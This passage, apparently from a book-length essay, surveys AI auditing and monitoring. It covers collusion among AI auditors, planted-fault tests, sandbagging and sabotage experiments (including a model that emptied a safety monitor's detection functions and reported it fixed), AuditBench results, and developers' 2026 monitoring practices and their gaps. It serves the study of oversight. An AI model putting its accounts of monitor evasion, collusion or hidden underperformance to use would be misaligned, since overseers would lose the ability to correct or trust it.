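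The argument also uses "general" to mean Turing-complete, which is a much weaker requirement than the word suggests. A cheap laptop is Turing-complete, apart from the limit on its memory. Even if an adequate supervisor has to be general in this sense, it can be much less intelligent than the delegate.

The theorem about the tower also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but the argument for making supervisors Turing-complete gives no reason for this. People could freeze M₁ so that they wouldn't have to predict what its next version would do, though they would still need to find out whether the frozen version was reliable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that this is possible in principle for a fixed, finite system, but the check may take impossibly long in the worst case. A frozen auditor might also fall behind a delegate that keeps improving.

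Finally, the proof that a bounded verifier can always miss something relies on a system built around the exact inputs the verifier will examine. An auditor can avoid this by choosing its inputs at random after the delegate is finished. As with random positions in Go, it will probably catch a common fault but miss a very rare one, including one that an attacker knows how to trigger. The audit is still useful, but it does not guarantee that the delegate has no faults.

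Großmann (2026) takes a similar view of such theorems in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The theorems describe the worst case, so verification may still be easy for some restricted systems and some properties. But Großmann thinks the worst case is the right case to study when people want a general guarantee, since even rare failures add up at scale. A system that fails once in a million actions and takes a billion actions a year will fail about a thousand times a year, and with a superintelligence even one failure might be unacceptable.

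The tower argument is therefore a good reason not to promise that a self-modifying superintelligence will stay safe forever, but it does little to justify ending audits. Gumbau Mezquita also treats it as an empirical question whether any particular system will ever misbehave in a way its verifier cannot detect.

### Whether the systems would collude

No theorem establishes whether peer auditors would report what they find. Negozio's boxes are meant to stop the systems from making deals. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that sufficiently intelligent systems could make deals by reasoning about one another's code.

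In his example, one system designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. It can do this without knowing what the checker wants. A person could not tell whether the commitment was real, but a superintelligent checker might verify it from the designer's code. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new superintelligence in its design, built to divide the universe between the two systems. The checker would recognise this but people would not.

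Yudkowsky writes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent." He expects 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity, because people cannot reason reliably about the systems' code and so cannot join their agreement.

The checker might accept even a very unreliable deal. Suppose it values the whole universe at 1 and its reward for reporting the designer at 0.01. If the deal has a probability *q* of succeeding, and the checker gets nothing if it fails, keeping quiet is worth *q*/2, which is more than the reward once *q* exceeds 2%. The same calculation applies to hidden messages in Negozio's protocol. Negozio argues that an undetected message has not been received, so it cannot support collusion. But a system might read a message and not report it if the offer in it is worth more than the reward.

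If the checker cares only about getting a high score on its current task, however, it has no use for half the universe, so the designer has nothing to offer it. Whether peer auditors will collude therefore depends partly on what they want and on how people set up their work. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, had already made this case in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He restates it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which traces the idea to a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. Drexler thinks people can readily prevent collusion by choosing the right conditions.

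| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| It works even if some systems refuse to join | A single refusal is enough to ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| They can communicate freely | They have only a few limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that others can observe | They make single decisions that others can hardly observe |
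| They all know that these conditions hold | They do not share knowledge of their situation |

Drexler adds that the conditions on the right are often good engineering anyway. A company that wants reliable answers would have several systems propose solutions and a varied group of critics look for flaws. It would use fixed models for separate tasks and give each only the information it needs. But as with any panel of auditors, adding critics helps only to the extent that they make different choices.

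Yudkowsky assumes that the systems have far-reaching goals, that they can verify one another's commitments, and that they prefer a share of a world without human control to anything people would offer. Under these assumptions, giving the systems different goals doesn't prevent a deal. If one system wants staples and the other paperclips, both would still rather have half the universe than have people switch them off. Only exactly opposed goals would leave them nothing to trade. Debate is meant to create such opposition through rewards, which works only if the debaters want nothing besides the reward.

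Drexler accepts that individual systems might try to deceive people. But he assumes that people can make the systems differ in ways that matter, control what each one knows and whom it can communicate with, and still get superintelligent work from them. His argument also requires someone to recognise a true accusation, even when it concerns a flaw that no person can understand. People could reject any design that draws an objection, but then a single mistaken or hostile critic could block every good design.

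Drexler's claim is easier to defend because he needs only one arrangement that works, while Yudkowsky's claim covers all sufficiently intelligent agents. Both could be right, because specialised systems that each answer one question and then stop might not collude, even if long-lived agents with their own goals would.

But developers may not be building the kind of system that Drexler recommends. OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack were mostly copies of one model, worked on the same benchmark and could read one another's messages, all conditions that Drexler expects to make collusion easy. The incident also shows that limits on communication can fail. It is not evidence that AI systems can make deals by reasoning about code, since the agents wrote to one another.

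Drexler's approach faces a further difficulty because the information an auditor needs can also help it collude. An auditor that can read the delegate's code and knows what the delegate is for will find more faults, but it can also more easily verify a secret commitment. In Negozio's protocol, the snapshot attached to each proof shows the other systems what they are judging, but it also gives them the code that Yudkowsky's deal requires. Negozio tries to prevent such a deal by denying the systems enough memory to simulate one another, but a system may be able to prove something about a program without running it. People could instead divide the code among many auditors so that none sees enough to verify a commitment, but these auditors would miss faults that arise only from how the parts work together.

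## Testing auditors with faults planted in advance

If two AI auditors report no fault, there may be none, or both auditors may be hiding one. People can find out which by planting a fault themselves, since they then know what the auditors should report and can score them without another auditor. Economists had already studied this idea as a way to keep human monitors honest.

### Paying a monitor to find what the owner hid

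Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to make a monitor do his job when looking takes effort and nobody can see whether he looked. Ann, a restaurant owner, hires Bob to compare the money in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without opening the till. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count the money. Rahman suggests that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count the money to know which report she will pay for.

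An owner can use the same trick with a worker, Friday, and his monitor, Robinson. The owner usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk. Friday earns his wage only if the owner told him to work and Robinson reports that he did. Robinson earns his only if his report matches what the owner told Friday. Suppose the owner tells Friday to shirk one day in ten, and Robinson's watching takes effort that he values at £1. The owner pays Robinson £2 for correctly reporting work and £18 for correctly reporting shirking.

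| What Robinson does | Pay when Friday works (90% of days) | Pay when Friday shirks (10% of days) | Average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports the truth | £2 | £18 | £2.60 |
| Rests and always reports "worked" | £2 | £0 | £1.80 |
| Rests and always reports "shirked" | £0 | £18 | £1.80 |

Robinson does best by watching Friday, even though nobody watches Robinson. The reward for reporting shirking has to be large because shirking is rare. If the owner ordered Friday to shirk on only one day in a thousand, the reward would have to be at least £1,000, or Robinson would do better to rest and report "worked" every day. The scheme also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner ordered, since both can then rest.

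Rahman's general theorem deals with the regress of monitors. Suppose Robinson finds a shortcut that produces the same reports as watching Friday would, whatever he does. The owner can't detect the shortcut but doesn't need to, because it exposes Friday's shirking just as well. By the same reasoning, people wouldn't need to know an AI auditor's motives if it reported what an honest auditor would report *in every situation*, but a test covers only some situations.

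Many organisations already use such tests. Airports show images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) gives an example of a planted test succeeding where a chain of supervisors had failed. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Judicial officials then set up a sting operation and had the corrupt members arrested. The officials did not need to be selfless, because the arrests helped their careers. Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle, each watching another, who need no fourth guard as long as the watching works. Strulovici (2021) is more pessimistic about chains in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring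 Chains*, concluding that no one guards the guardians if neighbouring guards care only about money and can make deals with each other, and if rewards and punishments are limited. A sting bypasses the chain because the tester knows the truth without relying on any guard's report.

### Looking for a goal that researchers had hidden

An AI auditor's developers can reward it during training or replace it with a better one, but to do either they need to know when its reports are right. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a secret fault and others try to find it. They trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it had this goal. Three of four human teams found the goal, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. The fourth team could only send the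 model questions and had no access to its weights or training data.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as the researchers like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported on an agent that investigated the same model and could talk to it, search its training data and inspect its internals. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to its first hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Success depended on the tools for searching the training data and reading the internals, which the losing human team had lacked.

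### Models that pretended to be weaker

Access mattered even more in a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran later that year. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors can recognise a sandbagging model, one that deliberately underperforms. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbaggers, and a blue team of similar size had to work out which ones.

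The red team built the sandbagger Cedar from a model with 70 billion parameters and trained it to imitate a model with 8 billion unless the input contained a password. When asked how many musical instruments were in a list that also included a couch and four chairs, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct answer, with it. Its mistakes looked natural because a weaker model would make them. The password let the red team prove that Cedar had the ability it was hiding.

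The second sandbagger, Oak, did worse only on hacking exercises. Its "password" was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to arouse suspicion. Yew, which was not sandbagging, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked strangely weak for its size.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from coin tosses. They suspected all three innocent models and judged only Cedar fit for release.

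In the second phase the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on one worked example may be enough to bring out an ability that a model is hiding, but it usually teaches little to a model that lacks the ability. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team raised their estimate that it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. They also correctly concluded that one other model was not sandbagging. They had no time to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where later analysis showed it would probably have worked, and they now wrongly concluded that Oak was not sandbagging. Their final score was two out of five.

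The blue team were surely more capable in general than the models they were auditing, yet in the first phase they did worse than chance. They failed because the red team had shaped the evidence to mislead them. A single training example then helped them more than another 100 hours of reading probably would have.

A tester who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to identify the sandbaggers. Training on one worked example restored the full performance of both, so Taylor and colleagues recommend it for any model that might be sandbagging. But someone has to supply the example, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that this may be impossible for open-ended tasks in which perfect performance is hard to demonstrate.

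### Evidence that got lost in the summary

An auditor can also find a fault and then lose track of it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. When an auditing agent asked one of these models to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, the model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and reported the problem fixed. The researchers added two harmless models and gave all five to a human auditor, along with about 2,100 transcripts of an automated agent's conversations with each model.

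The human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in its notes on individual conversations, but these findings were lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them. The human found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. In this case the human helped by checking the raw evidence before believing the summary, which did not require superhuman intelligence. Treutlein and colleagues did not test any models that sabotage subtly or behave well whenever they suspect a test. Such models would leave less for a human reader to find.

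### Fifty-six targets

A detection rate measured on only a handful of models is unreliable, so *AuditBench* contains 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with either example conversations that showed it or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit to it, using one of two methods. One used only examples of evasive answers. The other also penalised confessions and produced models that confessed less.

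The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and every set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool had another model write many varied texts for the audited model to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. This technique did not help when the agent had to write the texts itself, partly because it never tried the tool in two thirds of the investigations. A tool that pushed the audited model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted to misconduct they had never been trained for, and the agent followed these false leads.

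The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the target model had been trained. Across all tools, it averaged 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and had the harsher training. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered the agent's success rate.

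Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. An agent that always guessed the ten most common kinds of misconduct would sometimes be scored as successful without investigating anything. This is tolerable when the benchmark is used to compare tools, but dangerous if the score is used as a training reward.

### A small model trained to audit

In October 2026, Rosu and Wang used planted behaviours to train an auditor as well as to test one. They let Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate other models and used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever conduct earns a reward. They tried three kinds of reward:

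1. The first depended on how concerning the audited model's conduct appeared. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings, for example by pressing models for confessions.
2. The second was all or nothing and used models with a behaviour planted in their instructions. Haiku became aggressive and manipulative, and announced conclusions that it had not established.
3. For the third, a judge compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This was harder to exploit. In the best version, half of the training cases were models with nothing planted in them.

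The first reward repeats the mistake of paying Bob for every mismatch he reports. The second has a similar flaw, because if the till is short every night, a monitor can always assume a theft without penalty. Innocent models correspond to the nights when Ann takes nothing, and Rosu and Wang found they were needed to keep false alarms low.

With the third reward, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Haiku also scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. Its score for the realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus 4.6, although the training did not reward realism separately. Haiku's improvement carried over to the models in *AuditBench*, which have their behaviours trained into them and are harder to audit than models that follow hidden instructions.

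The trained Haiku had learned to run controlled experiments, changing one feature of a situation at a time and comparing the replies, instead of pushing the model to confess. People can teach this method, and it seems to have made up for a considerable difference in general capability.

But Opus 4.6 did not get the same training, and might have regained its lead if it had. Although Haiku caught up with a larger auditor, the experiment did not test whether Haiku could catch a much more capable delegate that was trying its best to hide something. Such a delegate could also learn about controlled experiments.

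### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

In Rahman's model, Friday's shirking looks the same whether or not the owner ordered it. An owner who doesn't want to lose a day's work could tell Friday to do something harmless, such as change the colour of his socks, and pay Robinson for reporting it. Rahman mentions this option, which works in the model because Robinson sees everything or nothing. A real monitor might learn to check only for changed socks. Likewise, an auditor that finds planted faults may have learned to notice signs that a fault was planted.

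Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, so a fault that arose gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find than a planted one. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models and had an AI agent look for them. The more readily a model put its bias into words, the more often the agent found it from conversation alone, with a correlation of 0.79.

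High scores can therefore reflect how easy the target is to audit as much as how capable the auditor is. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an improved version of the honesty tool helped an agent find 83% to 91% of the behaviours in one part of *AuditBench*. All the models in that part had learned from documents, which makes them easier to audit. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes models describe what they have learned. This method averaged 59% across all kinds of model in the benchmark.

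*AuditBench* gives little support to the reply that people need only a ranking of auditors, and that the best auditor of planted faults will probably also be the best at finding real ones. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those given the harsher training against confessing. Someone who had tested only on the easy group would have chosen the wrong tools for the hard one.

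It isn't clear whether planted faults are easier or harder to detect than those that arise naturally. Taylor and colleagues think that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags for its own reasons. But a model that has to reason about when to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, and Cedar didn't have to. The red team also trained Cedar specifically to deceive auditors, and a model with an accidental fault would not have had that training.

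Testers can reduce the problem by including faults that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that resembles the blue team's single example. They trained a model on blatant examples of some misconduct, but let the training change only a small share of its weights. A model that already has the misconduct hidden in it learns it quickly, while other models need to change more of their weights to learn it. The method first distinguished models with planted behaviours from harmless ones, which ten prompting methods had failed to do.

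Kane and colleagues then applied it to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5% of the weights it normally would, the model's false claims about running code reached 64% of their fully trained level, while the other two behaviors reached 0% of theirs. This agrees with the search, and nobody had planted the fault.

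A more basic problem is that planting a fault can fail. In the same study, Kane and colleagues screened 13 models from *AuditBench*, all based on a smaller model than Llama, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. If a tester doesn't check this, an honest auditor loses marks for missing a fault that is barely there.

### Faults that people cannot imagine

An auditor can use Kane and colleagues' method without knowing what triggers the misconduct, but must already suspect the misconduct to write examples of it. Planted faults have the same limit. All 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* came from people's ideas of what might go wrong, and a superhuman delegate might commit faults that no person would think of.

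People could ask an AI system to plant the faults. If the delegate designs processors, for example, the company could ask a separate copy of it for a processor with a secret back door, along with the input that opens it. The engineers may not understand how the back door works, but they can enter the input in a simulation of the chip and see the back door open. The input proves that the fault is real, just as the password proved what Cedar could do. The company can then give the design to its auditor and see whether it finds the back door.

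This would test an auditor on faults that humans couldn't think of, but the company has to trust the copy to try hard. If the copy wants real back doors to go unnoticed, it could plant crude ones for the auditor to find, and the company would overestimate its auditor. Rewarding the copy whenever the auditor fails would give it a reason to do its best, as the red team had. As in debate, this works only if the copy wants the reward more than it wants to protect the two systems' secrets.

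Many faults also have no secret input that proves they exist. A copy of the delegate might alter a rainfall forecast for a new reservoir and say that the change makes the forecast misleading. People could see the change but might be unable to tell whether it made the forecast worse, so the auditor's score would depend on the copy's word.

### Whether the auditor knows it is a test

An auditor that recognised the planted faults could report those and no others. Most research on recognising tests concerns the audited model, which may behave well when it suspects an audit. Automated audits have been fairly easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reports how often a judge found an audit more realistic than a record of real use. The rate would be about 50% if the two were indistinguishable, but it was 4.6%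 at first. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and code to work with raised it to 32.8%.

*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* combines two other techniques, one of which has the auditing agent criticise and rewrite its own messages. Together they tripled this measure of realism, and the audited models remarked less often that they were being tested. But the measure is not very reliable, because judges find a transcript more realistic if they see it second, according to Menon in *Measuring eval awareness*. A model might also notice a test without mentioning it.

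A better test is to hide planted faults among the auditor's ordinary work, as airports do with images of bombs. The auditor then has to judge each fault without knowing whether anyone else knows about it. Testers can also take work in which somebody found a real fault months later and give it to a fresh copy of the auditor as new work. Such a fault is certain to be realistic, and the fresh copy will not remember having seen it before, as a human auditor might. This second method is limited to faults that somebody eventually found.

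A few planted faults can be a strong deterrent if real ones are rare. Suppose 1,000 pieces of work contain one real fault and the tester plants ten more. An auditor that keeps quiet about one of these eleven faults has a ten in eleven chance of being caught. The following figures show how this changes if the auditor can recognise some of the planted faults but never mistakes a real fault for a planted one. The penalty is what the auditor would lose if caught, such as its chance to remain in use.

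| Planted faults that the auditor recognises | Chance that any other fault is planted | Silence pays if hiding a real fault is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 in 11 | 10 times the penalty |
| 90% | 1 in 2 | the penalty |
| 99% | 1 in 11 | one tenth of the penalty |

If an auditor recognises 90% of planted faults as tests, the tester can compensate by planting ten times as many, but this also spoils ten times as much work. The tester has less control over the penalty for not reporting a fault. The worst that people can do to an AI auditor is retrain it or stop using it, and an auditor that expects this to happen soon anyway has little to lose. If the fault is a back door that would let the auditor escape both, no penalty people could threaten would outweigh the gain, and only uncertainty about whether the back door is real would keep the auditor honest.

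## How AI developers justify their monitors in 2026

AI developers already rely on AI auditors, without waiting for one to pass tests like these. Inside their companies, AI agents write code, run experiments and help train new models, while other AI models, called monitors, check what the agents do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which monitors read transcripts of the agents' actions and flag whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then read the flagged transcripts, judge whether the conduct is worrying and decide how to respond.

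People see little that a monitor has not already picked out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the best monitors on everything would be very expensive, so developers often use cheap ones widely and keep stronger ones for riskier activity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. Much of this checking happens after the agent has acted, so a flag may come too late to prevent harm.

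### Coverage, capability and trust

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, has proposed a list of claims that a developer should be able to defend. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may be a close relative of the agent it watches. Their six claims about monitoring include these three:

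- **Coverage:** monitors run everywhere that the company uses agents internally.
- **Capability:** if a rogue internal deployment occurred, the monitors would detect it. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.
- **Trust:** the monitors are trusted.

Developers have left gaps in their monitors' coverage, which should be the easiest thing to establish because people can check whether a monitor was running without understanding what the agent was doing. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its internal monitoring. The monitors missed all agents outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and all subagents, which are agents that other agents start. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity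 tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to more tests.

People need to know what share of *misconduct* the monitors can see. An overall percentage may not show this, because agents may misbehave most in the unusual settings that a developer forgot to include. Records can also be incomplete. In the Hugging Face incident, about 10% of the agents' activity never reached the transcripts, so a monitor that read every transcript would still have missed it.

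Evidence that a monitor is capable has to come from cases where people know that misconduct took place. Charnock and colleagues collect the developers' own figures. Anthropic has reported that its monitors catch over 80% of test cases, and that its monitoring during training reliably detected about 90% of known reward hacks. It found that the training monitor held up against single attempts to disguise a hack but not against repeated ones, though it considers the second test unrealistically hard. OpenAI has reported that its monitors do better than employees at raising concerns. This comparison is useful, but it would not reflect well-hidden faults, because both the employees and the monitors would miss them.

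Such figures also depend heavily on how testers create the test cases. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), showing that invented attacks resemble the real ones a monitor would face is an unsolved problem.

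Even the higher miss rate might be good enough against misconduct that takes several steps. If a rogue deployment needed five steps and the monitor missed each one independently 23% of the time, it would miss all five only 0.06% of the time. But whatever hides the first step may well hide the others, in which case the chance of missing all five stays close to 23%.

None of this is evidence for trust. A monitor could catch every test case and keep quiet about a copy of itself that was doing real harm. The simplest way to support the trust claim is to use a model too weak to plan a concealment. A developer that uses a strong model needs the same assurances about the monitor as about any other agent. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four of these:

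1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. People would detect any reasoning about it.

If the agent and the monitor are the same model, the third assurance becomes circular. Much of the evidence that the agent never attempted subversion comes from the monitor's reports, so the developer would be trusting the model partly on the basis of its own reports. Lean's official kernel similarly checked the kernel meant to improve on it, but a kernel has no motive to deceive. To break the circle, the developer could plant misconduct by copies of the monitor and by other models, then compare how often the monitor reports each.

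An honest monitor may also be easy to persuade. During METR's three weeks at Anthropic, basic manipulation reliably fooled the monitors, even when their instructions included a warning about it.

### What a weaker monitor misses

The capability claim favours the strongest model available, while the trust claim often favours a weaker one. In January 2026 METR published measurements that give some idea of what a developer loses by choosing the weaker model. It gave each agent a main task, such as finding the number of votes cast in an Austrian election, and a side task hidden from the monitor, such as counting the odd numbers in a list. A run counted as uncaught if the agent completed the side task and the monitor did not flag the run. METR set the thresholds so that monitors flagged 5% of innocent runs.

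METR compared the models by their time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete by how long the task would take a person. Monitors with longer time horizons caught more of the side tasks, and agents with longer time horizons completed more of them without being caught. When the monitors could not see the agents' reasoning, the ratio between the two time horizons seemed to predict how often a side task went uncaught. If that holds more widely, a monitor that is good enough today will become inadequate as agents improve, and its developer will have to keep replacing it, as in a chain of overseers.

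Some of the failures had little to do with intelligence. Monitors fairly often described an odd action correctly and then decided it was not suspicious enough to flag. Sol had the same weakness when it wrote up the malicious pull request in the Hugging Face investigation. Better instructions might prevent some of these failures, and METR thinks it could have given its monitors better ones.

The experiment used only six main tasks and nine side tasks. METR also did not train the agents to hide what they were doing, and most of them were bad at it. Even GPT-5, the most capable agent in the test, often behaved quite suspiciously. The results are therefore better evidence that relative capability matters than of how often a monitor would catch an agent good at concealment.

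### What a monitor gains from reading the reasoning

METR also measured how much a monitor gains from better access. Against GPT-5, monitors caught 52% of successful side tasks on average when they saw only the agent's actions, and 80% when they could also read its reasoning. The monitors were no more intelligent in the second case, but they had less to work out because the agent had written down what it was trying to do. Charnock and colleagues cite this result as a reason for outside evaluators to ask whether a developer's monitors have access to the agent's reasoning.

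Access to the model's reasoning helped the monitors much less against Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out the revealing parts. The monitors also caught Claude very often without the summaries, which left less room for improvement.

An agent that knows it is doing something forbidden tends to reveal this in its reasoning, but one that is sincerely mistaken may convince the monitor, as Claude did when it thought real systems were simulated.

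A weaker monitor can compensate in this way only while agents reason in readable text. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how long that might last. They interviewed 25 experts for AISI and considered five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its written reasoning, its internal activity, its memory, and training that encourages it to be honest. They concluded that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode without effective intervention.

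AISI then tracked these properties while testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many were weakening by December, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Monitors therefore get less evidence from visible reasoning, while agents are becoming harder to catch from their actions alone. AISI thinks that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

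Developers have found similar problems in their own models. OpenAI's Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without alerting even monitors built to detect sandbagging.

Training can also accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Because of a technical error at Anthropic, the rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on what the model had written in its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering. A model rewarded this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good regardless of what it does next. People can discover such an error by inspecting the training system, even if they could never detect its effects in the transcripts.

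Monitors can also read a model's internal activity, which may be harder for the model to disguise than its prose. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

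In principle, a translation would let a person or a fairly simple monitor read thoughts that the agent never wrote down. But the reader cannot compare the translation with the original, so developers need to test the translating tool. They could give a model a known piece of information and check whether it appears in the translation. As with planted faults, success on simple facts would be weaker evidence that the tool would correctly translate a plan no person had thought of.

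### Low risk because the models could not do much

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer combines such evidence into an argument. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's conduct is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that people would avert a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The report also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

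METR published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of Anthropic's document. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the document "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

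Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If the methods report "low" in 95% of low-risk cases but also in 70% of high-risk cases, a report of "low" reduces that chance only to 7.6%. If the methods reported "low" in just 10% of high-risk cases, the same report would reduce it to 1.2%.

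A model's inability to cause serious harm is a good reason to trust it, but developers have to establish that inability again for each stronger model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made those deployments highly robust against attempts to stop them. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

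### Evaluators inside the company

The developer has written the argument for its monitors, built the monitors and trained the agents. One proposal for ending the regress is an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get roughly an employee's access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. People would then trust the monitors because these evaluators had checked them, and trust the evaluators for the same reasons they trust any external accountant.

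Access is the strongest argument for the idea. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders also can't easily see how a company's monitoring works. In March, METR found a flaw that could cause Anthropic's systems to misclassify an agent's activity, so that a monitor would be much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The METR employee who found it needed to see how the monitoring worked, but did not need to be more capable than the agents.

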